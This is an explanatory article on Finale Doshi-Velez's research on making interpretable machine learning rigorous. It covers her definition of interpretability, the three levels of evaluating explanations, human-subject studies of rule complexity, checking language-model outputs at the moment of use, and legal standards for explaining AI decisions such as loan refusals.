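# Finale Doshi-Velez on making interpretable machine learning a rigorous science

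## What interpretability is and when a system needs it

Interpretability in machine learning means that people can understand what a model does and why. Finale Doshi-Velez, the Herchel Smith Professor in Computer Science at Harvard, has worked on it since the mid-2010s, mostly for use in medicine. She studied aerospace engineering and physics at MIT, then earned a master's degree at Cambridge and a doctorate at MIT, and began her research in robotics. In an interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, she recalled talking to 40 laboratories towards the end of her doctorate because she wanted work that affected real life more directly. A postdoctoral position in health was the one that fit. Been Kim, her co-author on the work this section explains, was at Google Brain in 2017 and is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind.

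Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* that researchers in their field agreed little on what interpretability meant, although Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on the subject in five years. The paper is better known by its later title, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Some researchers concluded that a model must be interpretable because it was useful in practice. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as lists of if-then rules or linear models with few features, and then looked for the best-performing model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

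Doshi-Velez and Kim gave this intuition some credit. It passes a first test, because people are the right judges of whether people understand something. But it cannot settle whether every model in a favoured class is equally easy to follow, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that reasons from a few typical examples. At a conference tutorial a few months later, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), the presenters had the audience follow decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, and clap or stomp according to the answer they reached. The first tree had three questions. The last had more than twenty, and was followed by a question about which feature mattered most overall. A rule for when to go to the beach likewise grew from two conditions to fifteen. All of these models belonged to classes that researchers routinely called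 interpretable.

### One loan, several kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide loan applications, and the model turns down a woman's application. If the bank's staff can see her application and the refusal but cannot follow how the model got from one to the other, the model is a black box. Size and complexity are common causes of this opacity. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adds two more, deliberate concealment and a lack of technical knowledge.

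The bank could switch to a model simple enough to read directly, or it could keep the black box and apply a separate method to the finished model to produce a post hoc explanation. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) describes two popular methods. One, LIME, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour on cases close to hers. The other gives her a counterfactual, a statement of how the output would change if an input were different. For example, it might tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

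Both are local explanations, because they give reasons for one decision. A global explanation describes a model's general patterns, such as how it treats income across all applicants. The counterfactual about £45,000 could be true even if the model lent to people in the next district on £25,000. It would give the applicant a reason for the decision about her, but it wouldn't help an auditor detect discrimination.

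Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or to present it "in understandable terms to a human". They adapted this from a dictionary and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. The definition is minimal, and most of its meaning depends on who the human is, since a model that a statistician finds easy to understand may be opaque to an applicant. Still, it has lasted, and *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) uses a version of it.

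The definition also separates interpretability from the qualities people use it to check. Fairness means a system does not discriminate against protected groups, privacy means it protects sensitive information in the data, and reliability means it keeps performing when inputs or parameters vary. Causality means that when someone changes an input, the change the model predicts also happens in the real world. Trust means users have confidence in the system. A model could be easy to read and still lack all of these qualities. According to the tutorial slides, "Interpretability is not safety", but it can help expose safety issues.

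### The argument from incompleteness

Why would anyone check fairness or safety by such a roundabout route? Doshi-Velez and Kim answer that the need comes from incompleteness, a gap in how people have formalised the problem. They do not number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. People want some things from a system that they cannot fully specify.
2. Nobody can fully optimise or test for what they have not specified.
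3. An explanation can make the gap visible to a person, who can then judge it.

The tutorial borrows an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because doctors considered them to be in great danger and treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients lower priority. More test data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule, since the same doctors had treated those patients too. The hospital needed something like the risk without special treatment, but nobody had specified that. A doctor who reads "asthma, therefore lower risk" can see the problem at once.

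The first premise is a matter of degree, since people can specify some goals better than others. The second is close to true by definition. The third is the most likely to be wrong, since it is a claim about what happens when people read actual explanations. The asthma case is a favorable example for it because the rule was short and any doctor knew enough to object.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location that combines several sources. The estimate may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it formally. Small datasets and limited sensors cause the same kind of uncertainty. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified, and according to the tutorial, more data or a cleverer algorithm won't help.

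Doshi-Velez made much the same distinction in her interview with The Harvard Crimson, this time about hospital records. Noise in a measurement is relatively easy to handle, because a modeler can assume a true value, treat the measurement as a noisy version of it, and model both. But one hospital may run a test on everybody who comes into the emergency room, while another runs it only on patients a doctor is worried about. At the second hospital, a missing result means that no doctor was concerned. The data don't include this explanation, so a person has to supply it.

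The 2017 paper gives five kinds of case in which a system needs interpretability. In science, people want knowledge but can't fully specify what it is, so they ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. In safety, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a person's idea of a fair loan decision may be too abstract to encode, and people notice some biases only afterwards. For example, word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that programs learn from text, picked up gender bias from their data without anyone intending it. A system's objective can also fail to match its purpose, as when a clinical system aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients are likely to stick to the treatment. Finally, goals can compete, as privacy does with prediction quality.

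Of these five cases, the argument best fits safety, ethics and mismatched objectives. It fits science less well, because a scientist wants the explanation itself and may have no further goal to check. Trade-offs are an even odder fit, because both goals may be perfectly well specified, and what is missing is how much of one people would give up for the other. The tutorial gives the example of several depression drugs with different side effects. An explanation of how a model ranks them can show a patient that there is a choice to make, but it cannot make that choice.

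### Systems that need no explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim name ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that operate without explanations. Explanation is unnecessary, they argue, when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. So a gap in the specification creates a need for explanation only if unacceptable results would also have significant consequences.

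Postal sorting easily qualifies as a task that doesn't need interpretability. Everyone agrees on the right answer for a given envelope, people usually notice a wrong answer when the letter goes astray, and the result is usually just a delay. Collision avoidance has extremely high stakes, so its exemption from needing interpretability depends entirely on the claim that engineers have studied the problem well.

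That claim is a judgement, and it can be wrong. A validation record covers the failures that somebody thought to test for and those that have already happened. If a whole type of encounter is missing from both, the record looks just as clean. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, cite the airline and car industries as fields with established safety tests, but concede that those industries' guidelines sometimes turn out to be incomplete. This doesn't show that pilots need explanations. A pilot with seconds to act needs a reliable instruction, and incident reports or new tests may be a better way to find what the validation missed. But anyone who grants the exemption should be able to say which failures the validation would have caught.

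Exempting ad servers looks like a mistake. In their 2021 article, the same two authors list targeted news and advertising among the areas so new that the public has not agreed on what to allow. A system without agreed limits is incompletely specified by their own definition, so the exemption has to rest on low stakes. That is hard to reconcile with their including ads in a discussion of accountability.

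### Lipton: one word for several properties

Lipton (2016) had already argued, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that researchers were using "interpretability" for several distinct ideas. A model may be simulatable, meaning that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It may be decomposable, so that each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. Its training procedure may be transparent, for instance because it provably arrives at a unique solution. Post hoc explanations differ from these three because they need not reveal how the model works.

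A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The training of linear models is well understood, but to match a neural network they often need heavily engineered inputs that mean little to a reader. A neural network can use nearly raw inputs that a reader can understand, but its training is not guaranteed to succeed on a new problem.

Lipton accepts that specifications can fail to capture all of our goals. He traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between a model's formal objective and real-world costs, which is nearly the incompleteness argument. But he weakens the premise that explanations make gaps visible, because whether they do depends on the explanation and the gap. A proof about training, for example, doesn't help the woman who wanted a loan. Some explanations could even hide the gap. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please an audience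 may produce plausible but misleading ones, and he compares these to admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguises discrimination.

The best reply to Lipton's objection is to grant it and make narrower claims. Doshi-Velez, in *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk, had already called the desire for interpretability as vague as a request for "good predictions". Researchers still pursue prediction, but they say which measure they mean, such as average accuracy or sensitivity. Buchholz turns this into a procedure of first settling what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose, then choosing a method to fit. Lipton's objection defeats the claim "this model is interpretable", but not a testable claim such as "this explanation helps loan officers find wrongful refusals". The 2017 definition does not by itself require such narrow claims. Doshi-Velez and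 Kim left that to their three-level evaluation scheme, which ranges from tests with experts doing their real work down to measurable proxies.

### Krishnan: the same ends by other means

Maya Krishnan raises a more fundamental objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people often want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that they can pursue those ends without interpreting anything. Insisting on interpretability therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem. The bank, for example, could check for discrimination by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups, without looking inside its model.

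An explanation may also fail to provide the justification people hoped for. In a summary of Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* that has the same title, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. *Justifiability and AI* similarly distinguishes the reasons that move an agent to act from the reasons that make the act right. Krishnan does not call for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and says she has no decisive case for doing so.

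Her objection concerns the premise that people cannot specify what they want. When they can state their goal directly, they can measure it, and the gap closes. She also shows that the argument is missing a step, because even if an explanation reveals a gap, something else might reveal it better.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, as money is in daily life. But money has that status because shops accept it, and the dispute is about whether explanations help achieve other goals at all.

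Kim and Doshi-Velez answer the objection better by accepting half of it. One of their tutorial slides reads, "Once formalized, you may not need interpretability." In their 2021 article, they accordingly treat explanation as one tool among several, alongside performance tests, monitoring after release and mathematical guarantees. Monitoring can pick up many small disparities in loan decisions that a person reading explanations would miss. But someone usually has to decide in advance what data to collect. A bank that compares refusals by race, gender and age will learn nothing about a group it never thought to list. Krishnan is right about aims that people can write down, so the case for explanation has to rest on aims they have not thought of.

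In 2021 Kim and Doshi-Velez credited post hoc methods with helping people discover flaws they were not looking for. A paper Kim published a year later with Julius Adebayo and two other colleagues casts doubt on that. It is about spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that a model relies on although they have no real connection to the answer. Kim writes on her own page that if you don't know which spurious correlations your model may have, you can't test for them, and many existing interpretability methods can't help you either. The finding concerns post hoc explanations, so it leaves open whether people do better with models they can read directly, as doctors could read the asthma rule.

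## Three ways to test an explanation

Whether doctors would notice a rule like "asthma, therefore lower risk" is something an experiment can settle. Suppose a hospital ranks pneumonia patients with a short list, and staff read it from the top until a rule applies:

1. If the patient is over 80 and breathing fast, the risk is high.
2. If the patient has asthma, the risk is low.
3. If the patient has heart failure, the risk is high.
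4. Otherwise, the risk is medium.

Only the asthma rule comes from a real case. Most people would call this list interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of evidence that could support that claim. The three kinds differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real work.

### Experts, laypeople and proxies

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. The hospital would give its doctors actual cases, some with the list and some without, and count how many wrongly ranked patients they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, to see how much a good colleague would have helped. If doctors have little time, researchers can give them a shorter or partial version of the task. This test provides the strongest evidence and is the right one for anyone with a particular application in mind. It is also the most expensive,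 and a result from one hospital may not hold for another hospital or disease.

The pneumonia case is also hard to test because somebody has to decide which patients the list ranked wrongly. If researchers scored the doctors against recorded deaths, a doctor who overruled the asthma rule would lose marks, because the rule matches those records. The experiment needs a standard from outside the records, such as the judgment of a panel of specialists. Explanations are needed when a problem is incompletely specified, which also makes them harder to test.

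Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can do it. It costs less, draws on a much larger pool of participants, and suits general questions, such as which explanations people follow best when they are short of time. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three designs:

- In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. On the hospital's list, a 60-year-old with asthma and heart failure is low risk, because the asthma rule comes first.
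- In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output, and say what would have to change to get a different one. The same patient would be high risk without the asthma.

A layperson could answer a hundred such questions correctly without ever doubting the asthma rule. The main weakness of human-grounded tests is that simplifying the task may remove the part that mattered. Forced choice has another problem, which is that people can prefer an explanation they have misunderstood.

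Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores an explanation by a proxy, such as the number of rules (four here) or conditions (also four), which a program can easily compute for thousands of lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy or the class of models. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Its weakness is that the proxy may have little to do with what people need. For example, changing this list to say "asthma, therefore high risk" would not change its score.

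Doshi-Velez and Kim say that researchers should choose among these tests by matching the evaluation to the claim. A count is enough to show that this list is shorter than others with the same accuracy. To show that people can follow it, researchers need to test it with people. If they claim that it helps doctors catch dangerous mistakes, they need to test it with doctors, or at least run an experiment with a closely related task.

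### A matrix of tasks and methods

Simpler tests are most useful if they predict the results of more demanding ones. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well the method worked on the task. One cell might hold the performance of doctors who used a decision tree less than four levels deep to identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

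If enough cells in the table of tasks and methods were filled, researchers could use matrix factorisation to look for patterns. It gives each task and each method a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a task's list by a method's list item by item and adding up the products roughly reproduces the known results. The same calculation then predicts the empty cells, much as a film service predicts ratings. The numbers have no labels, so researchers would have to guess what they represent and test the guesses.

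Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that tasks may differ in their time limits, since a bedside decision allows seconds or minutes while a scientist may have days. Tasks may also differ in the user's expertise. A clinician who already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental disorders can handle the two as one unit, and may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts. Tasks may also differ in whether the user needs a local or a global explanation, and in which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly. Methods may differ in their cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. The important differences could be in the chunks' form (raw features, named concepts or typical examples), their number, or how they combine.

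Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that the matrix would be very expensive, because every cell needs its own application-grounded experiment. The results would also need a common scale, and how to compare fewer missed pneumonias with fewer unfair loans is not obvious. The hypothesised factors are easier to study, because researchers can vary them one at a time in cheap experiments with laypeople.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

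Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, ran such experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand to resemble rules a machine might learn. Participants used the rules to recommend food or medicine to aliens. They had no prior beliefs about what aliens should eat, so their answers depended on the rules alone.

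Lage and colleagues varied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments. One changed the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines) and of each rule's output (2 or 5 terms). Another changed how often the relevant conditions recurred, from two to five times. The third introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, their version of cognitive chunks. In the pneumonia list, "over 80 and breathing fast" could be such a concept. The researchers either named each concept on a separate line, as the list might do by first defining "frail", or wrote it out inside the rules.

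Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 367 of them. Participants answered forward simulation questions, verification questions (does this recommendation agree with the rules?) and counterfactual questions. In this version of the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one observation would change the correctness of a recommendation.

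New concepts slowed people most. Each one added about six seconds to the time for a correct answer, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Each extra line added only about one second, and repeated conditions had no significant effect. The paper's text reports a significant effect of length only for food, but its regression table points to medicine. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier round of the experiments, each new concept added 8.4 seconds for food and 4.6 for medicine. The peer-reviewed version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), ranks new concepts first, then size, then repetition. This ranking matters to designers because many had concentrated on reducing overlap between rules, a form of repetition.

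Naming and defining a concept made people 8 to 13 seconds slower. Lage and colleagues suggest this was because readers had to look in two places instead of one. A doctor doesn't need to look up a familiar term like "sepsis", so the slowdown may not apply to experts reading about their own field.

None of the three kinds of complexity significantly changed how many answers were right, but the type of question did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. Complexity may still reduce accuracy, as well as slow people down, in other conditions. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they dropped nearly 60% of the recruits, almost all for failing practice questions. In pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply under time pressure, which doctors at the bedside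 also face.

The alien setting also limits what the experiments can show about safety. It kept out prior beliefs, but a doctor would use prior knowledge to object to the asthma rule. Lage and colleagues accept that future work has to connect these basic tasks to finding errors.

Even a proxy that works on one task may fail on another. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained hundreds of accurate models per dataset and ranked them by four proxies. For decision trees, these were the number of nodes, the average path length, the number of features in the whole tree and the number of features along a path. The top model by one proxy could rank far down by another.

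So the team chose models by testing them on people. Machine learning researchers predicted the outputs of one model after another, and each model's score was a fixed time limit minus their average response time. A search program used the scores to choose which model to try next. After ten rounds, people were faster on both datasets. The search ended with a tree with few nodes and short paths for data on poisonous mushrooms, but one with few features for census data. With one search per dataset, this difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason to check a proxy again whenever the task changes.

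### Letting users choose the trade-off

If tasks need different things, a method could let users say what they want. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, a team that includes Doshi-Velez, built such a method for local explanations that give each input feature a score. They turn four properties into quantities that should be small:

- Unfaithfulness is the distance between the scores and the model's gradient, which is how much the output changes when each feature changes slightly.
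- Instability is how much the explanations of similar inputs differ.
- Roughness is how much the scores of similar features differ within one explanation, such as those of neighbouring pixels.
- Complexity is the total size of the scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. It is low when most scores are zero.

The user gives each property a weight, λ, and the program finds the explanation with the smallest total:

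λ₁ × unfaithfulness + λ₂ × instability + λ₃ × roughness + λ₄ × complexity

The weights matter because the properties conflict. Unless a model is linear, its gradient changes from one patient to the next, so scores that follow the gradient closely cannot also stay the same for similar patients. Older methods balance the properties only indirectly. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over a neighbourhood around the input, and a larger neighbourhood is supposed to give more stable explanations. On a simple cubic function, Tadesse and colleagues found that enlarging the neighbourhood made the explanation less faithful without making it more stable.

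They cite earlier studies with people to show that users need different balances of properties. People who audited a model for compliance did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones. Stable explanations worked better for what-if questions, and smooth ones for spotting bias. These findings form a small part of the 2017 matrix, with properties in place of methods.

The team's tests used mathematical functions and an image classifier, without human participants. The results support the claim that their method reaches a chosen balance more reliably than its rivals, but they don't show that users can get exactly the explanation their task needs. A hospital would still have to run an experiment with its doctors to learn which weights help them.

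### How many researchers test with people

Few researchers run such experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people. The team read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported such tests.

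The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss any study that a paper's abstract did not mention in the expected words, and the team did not read the other 18,000 papers. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three such conferences, while 77% proposed a new method. The 11% is also approximate, because a language model labelled the papers and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. By each of these counts, roughly 80% or more of the papers had no test with people.

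Some of those papers followed the 2017 rule, which allows a proxy test for a claim about a proxy. But the proxy should already have evidence behind it, and Suh and colleagues found that many papers treated short or plain-language explanations as obviously clear. The tests that did take place were often weak. Some researchers just asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared it with an explanation full of obvious mistakes. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

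Moshkovitz and colleagues believe researchers know about the problem but have prioritized methods over goals. They propose a checklist that asks for a precise definition of the goal, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real use, and an evaluation of the explanation in that use with the people concerned. They also want reviewers to reward this work as much as new methods.

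Their main addition to the three levels is to treat every proxy as a hypothesis about one task. The hospital could use the number of rules as a measure only after an experiment had shown that doctors catch more errors with shorter lists. This is stricter than the 2017 scheme, which let researchers rely on proxies validated elsewhere, but the mushroom and census results suggest it is justified. It also brings back the experiments with people that proxies were meant to avoid. An experiment with doctors is worthwhile if the hospital will then compare hundreds of lists, but not if it has only two to choose from. Practitioners need guidance of this kind, since 44% of the 34 the team surveyed did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

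### Language models and checking at the moment of use

All three levels assume that researchers can test a system before people rely on it. Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, who studies human-computer interaction at Harvard, argue that this assumption fails for many uses of large language models. They make this argument in *Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman* (2024), which they sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with a working paper called *Contextual Evaluation of AI*.

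They give two reasons. The first is the number of possible inputs and outputs. Engineers can test a digit-reading system on a new country's digits before using it there, but nobody can list all the documents that people will ask a language model to summarise. The second is that the right output depends on the user. One doctor may want a summary of a patient's history to look for chronic conditions, and another to look for risks from a new drug. A summary that serves the first doctor well could endanger the second doctor's patient.

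Doshi-Velez and Glassman still want tests in advance, including benchmarks that marginalised communities write for their own languages. But they think such tests can only reveal problems, and that a good result is no reason for confidence. For uses that depend heavily on personal context, their gold standard is task-time validation, in which users check each output as they work. They rank it above benchmarks and above user studies in which researchers assign the tasks. Such studies would include many application-grounded experiments. They make an exception for narrow, repetitive uses, such as summarising clinical notes for one hospital department, where enough testing could justify trust.

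They argue that inspecting the model itself doesn't solve the problem, because language models are "too big to interpret for global qualities", such as whether the models generally rely on the right features. Many researchers have been trying to do better with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, in the hope that each one stands for something a person can name. If the features captured what the model relies on, strengthening or weakening one should change its behaviour as expected. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested this, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite its finding that sparse autoencoders steered models less well than simpler methods did.

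That result supports Doshi-Velez and Glassman but doesn't prove them right, because a feature could describe a model's behaviour accurately and still be a poor means of changing it. The result also covers only one family of tools, so the obstacle may be the tool rather than the model's size. For now, the result gives a hospital no reason to read a model's features instead of checking its outputs.

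The checking then falls to users, and Doshi-Velez and Glassman concede that people will only do it if it is easy most of the time. It is easy when an answer comes with a link to its source, but omissions are much harder to check. A doctor can look up a drug that a summary mentions, but to find one that it left out, she would have to read the records herself, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest that the system could also summarise or group what it omitted, but they recognise that this output, too, could sound confident and be wrong.

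The evidence on how well people do this checking is not encouraging. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people made the most mistakes when they had to work out the effect of a change, even with rule sets of at most ten lines. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations made people trust the system more and made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Doshi-Velez and other colleagues tested clinicians' reliance on such advice directly, in an experiment on choosing antidepressants.

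Task-time validation does not by itself show whether users are good at catching errors. A doctor who misses an omission doesn't know it, so her satisfaction with a summary is weak evidence that the summary is complete. To test this, researchers would have to remove known facts from summaries and count how many of the gaps doctors noticed during their usual work. That would be an application-grounded experiment, the most expensive kind in the 2017 scheme.

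## What the law can ask an AI system to explain

A doctor who doubts an AI summary can check it against the patient's records, but a woman whose bank used a model to turn down her loan application can't check the decision, because the bank owns the model and the data. She will learn the bank's reasons only if it volunteers them or the law requires it to give them.

Doshi-Velez worked on what the law should require with Mason Kortz, a lawyer at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, and a Harvard working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the result, which means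 answering at least one of three questions:

- **What were the main factors?** A court may need to confirm that a custody ruling took account of the child's interests, or that a prosecution did not take account of race.
- **Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?** This helps when a decision-maker may use a piece of information for some purposes but not for others.
- **Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?** A bank may properly rely on income, but not heavily for one applicant and barely at all for another like her.

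All three are about particular decisions, so the explanations in question are mostly local ones.

### When people are owed an explanation

Explanations take time and effort, and nobody has to explain everything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects an explanation under three conditions:

1. The decision affected someone other than the decision-maker. An investor who loses his own savings owes nobody an account of it, but one who loses a client's money may.
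2. Knowing about an error would be useful, because the victim could get compensation or future decisions could improve. A casino gains nothing by learning why a gambler made a winning bet at roulette.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error. The suspicion may come from the inputs (a lender never looked at the credit report), from the result (a self-driving car swerves off an empty road) or from incentives (company directors could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense).

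These are matters of degree, and strong grounds for suspicion can make up for a minor harm. They also resemble the outline of a US civil case, in which the plaintiff must show an injury the court can remedy and then some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer.

The details of the law are much less uniform. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge mistakes. But nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, although that may have mattered just as much to the defendant. One justification is that jurors who had to explain themselves in public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Another is that challenges to jury decisions would weaken confidence in trials and overload the courts.

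Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an AI system isn't subject to social pressure, so the law doesn't need to shield it as it shields juries. This answers the worry about popular verdicts. It is a weaker answer to the worry about clogged courts, because a bank that had to defend every automated refusal could also fill a court's calendar.

### Probing a decision from outside

Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explanation from transparency, in reply to the description of AI systems as indecipherable black boxes, which was common in 2017. A court needs to know how certain factors affected one outcome. It doesn't need to follow the flow of bits through a model, just as it doesn't ask how signals passed through a loan officer's neurons. An investigator can find out how a factor affected the outcome by changing the inputs and watching the output. To test whether race affected a loan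 decision, for example, she can resubmit the application with only the race changed. If the decision changes too, she has what the law requires without the bank having to reveal its code.

An explanation obtained by probing is narrower than their definition, which calls for a description of a process. Probing shows which inputs made a difference, but not why the model came to use them. It can therefore show that race affected the decision without showing whether the bank had been careless with its training data.

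The bank's explanation to the applicant must also be causal. If the bank says that income decided her case, she will expect to get the loan if her income rises. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this property counterfactual faithfulness. They treat the explanation as a separate rule that predicts from the same inputs as the model. If x is her application, ŷ the model's decision and ỹ the explanation's prediction, the explanation is faithful when ỹ = ŷ for x and for applications that differ slightly from x.

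Suppose, with invented numbers, that she earns £40,000 and the bank says it refused her because her income was below £45,000. Read as a rule, this predicts a loan at £45,000 or more and a refusal below that, whatever else changes. An investigator tries five small changes:

| Change to her application | Explanation predicts | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £43,000 | Refusal | Refusal |
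| Income rises to £46,000 | Loan | Loan |
| Savings rise by £500 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Loan term shortens by a year | Refusal | Refusal |
| Address moves to the next district | Refusal | Loan |

The explanation matches the model in four of five cases, so it is 80% faithful on this test. The mismatch is more useful than the score because it shows that her district affected the decision and that the bank left it out of the explanation. The explanation would have scored 100% if the investigator had varied only income, so the score means little without a list of the changes tested.

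A regulator could repeat the test for everyone the bank refused. Suppose the explanations passed every check for 930 people out of 1,000. The regulator could accept that 93% or require a higher rate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues like this flexibility because it would let a system use more complex logic in the few cases that need it. But those cases may involve people with unusual circumstances, who have the most reason to ask what happened.

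### Explanations chosen by an interested party

The bank also has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg and her colleagues contrast this situation with cooperative ones in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck et al., 2022). Engineers debugging their own model want to know what is wrong with it, whereas a bank that expects a discrimination claim wants an explanation that nobody can contest.

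With post hoc methods, the bank can choose the method, its settings, the comparison data, and even which of several equally accurate models to explain. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a public dataset of German credit applicants, which has 20 features per person. When they compared two types of model on a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other.

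Counterfactual faithfulness doesn't solve this problem, because all 100 counterfactuals can be true. The bank can tell the woman about her income and leave out her district.

The 2017 paper offers partial answers. It treats a decision-maker's incentive to act badly as a reason to demand an explanation. It also calls for guidelines from policymakers to keep explanations faithful, and suggests that separate companies could specialise in explaining others' systems. Such companies would help only if the bank could not choose one for its flattering explanations.

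Bordt and colleagues go further. They argue that an examiner must be able to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it at all, and that once she can, she should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. This is close to the position of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who already had in mind tests such as resubmitting an application with a different race. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, and insist only that the examiner, not the bank, designs and runs them. They are right about this, because the feasibility argument works against an unwilling bank only if someone independent has the right to test its model.

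### Protected attributes and their proxies

Changing one attribute at a time can mislead even an independent examiner. If the bank never gave its model the applicants' race, the examiner has no race entry to change, but the model may still use a proxy for race, such as district or shopping habits.

As a remedy, Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that the bank collect the protected attribute. Testers need this data to tell whether the model has in effect reconstructed the attribute from other information. They can use it to check how closely district tracks race, and whether applicants with similar finances but different races get different answers. The bank would have to restrict these records to testing. Otherwise an employee could look up an applicant's race and combine it with the model's recommendation, even if the model had passed every test.

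Somebody still has to decide which differences to include in a counterfactual test. If the woman had been of another race, she might also have lived elsewhere and had a different job. The 2017 paper describes the same difficulty with a security system that recognises faces. Testing it for gender bias would require a second face that differed only in gender. If nobody recorded the attribute, the paper suggests that a court could draw an inference against the party that should have kept the information, or that the two sides could agree on a substitute measure.

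European lawmakers have since moved towards allowing such collection. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Companies may now process sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, this permission previously covered high-risk systems and now extends to all AI systems and models. The amendment does not oblige most companies to look for bias, and companies that do look may not pass the sensitive data to other parties. This restriction protects applicants' privacy but makes the work of the outside examiners whom Bordt and colleagues recommend harder.

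### Statistics, guarantees and the human standard

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other ways to hold AI systems accountable. The first is a theoretical guarantee, a proof that a system has some property, as with encryption. They call it the gold standard where people can fully formalise both the problem and the solution, but say that in most cases people can't. The second is statistical evidence, such as a comparison of a bank's refusal rates, which can reveal discrimination across many decisions. But it cannot establish whether the bank wronged a particular applicant, and people can gather it only after some bad outcomes have occurred. Explanation is best suited to cases where the problem is incompletely specified or the inputs may be wrong.

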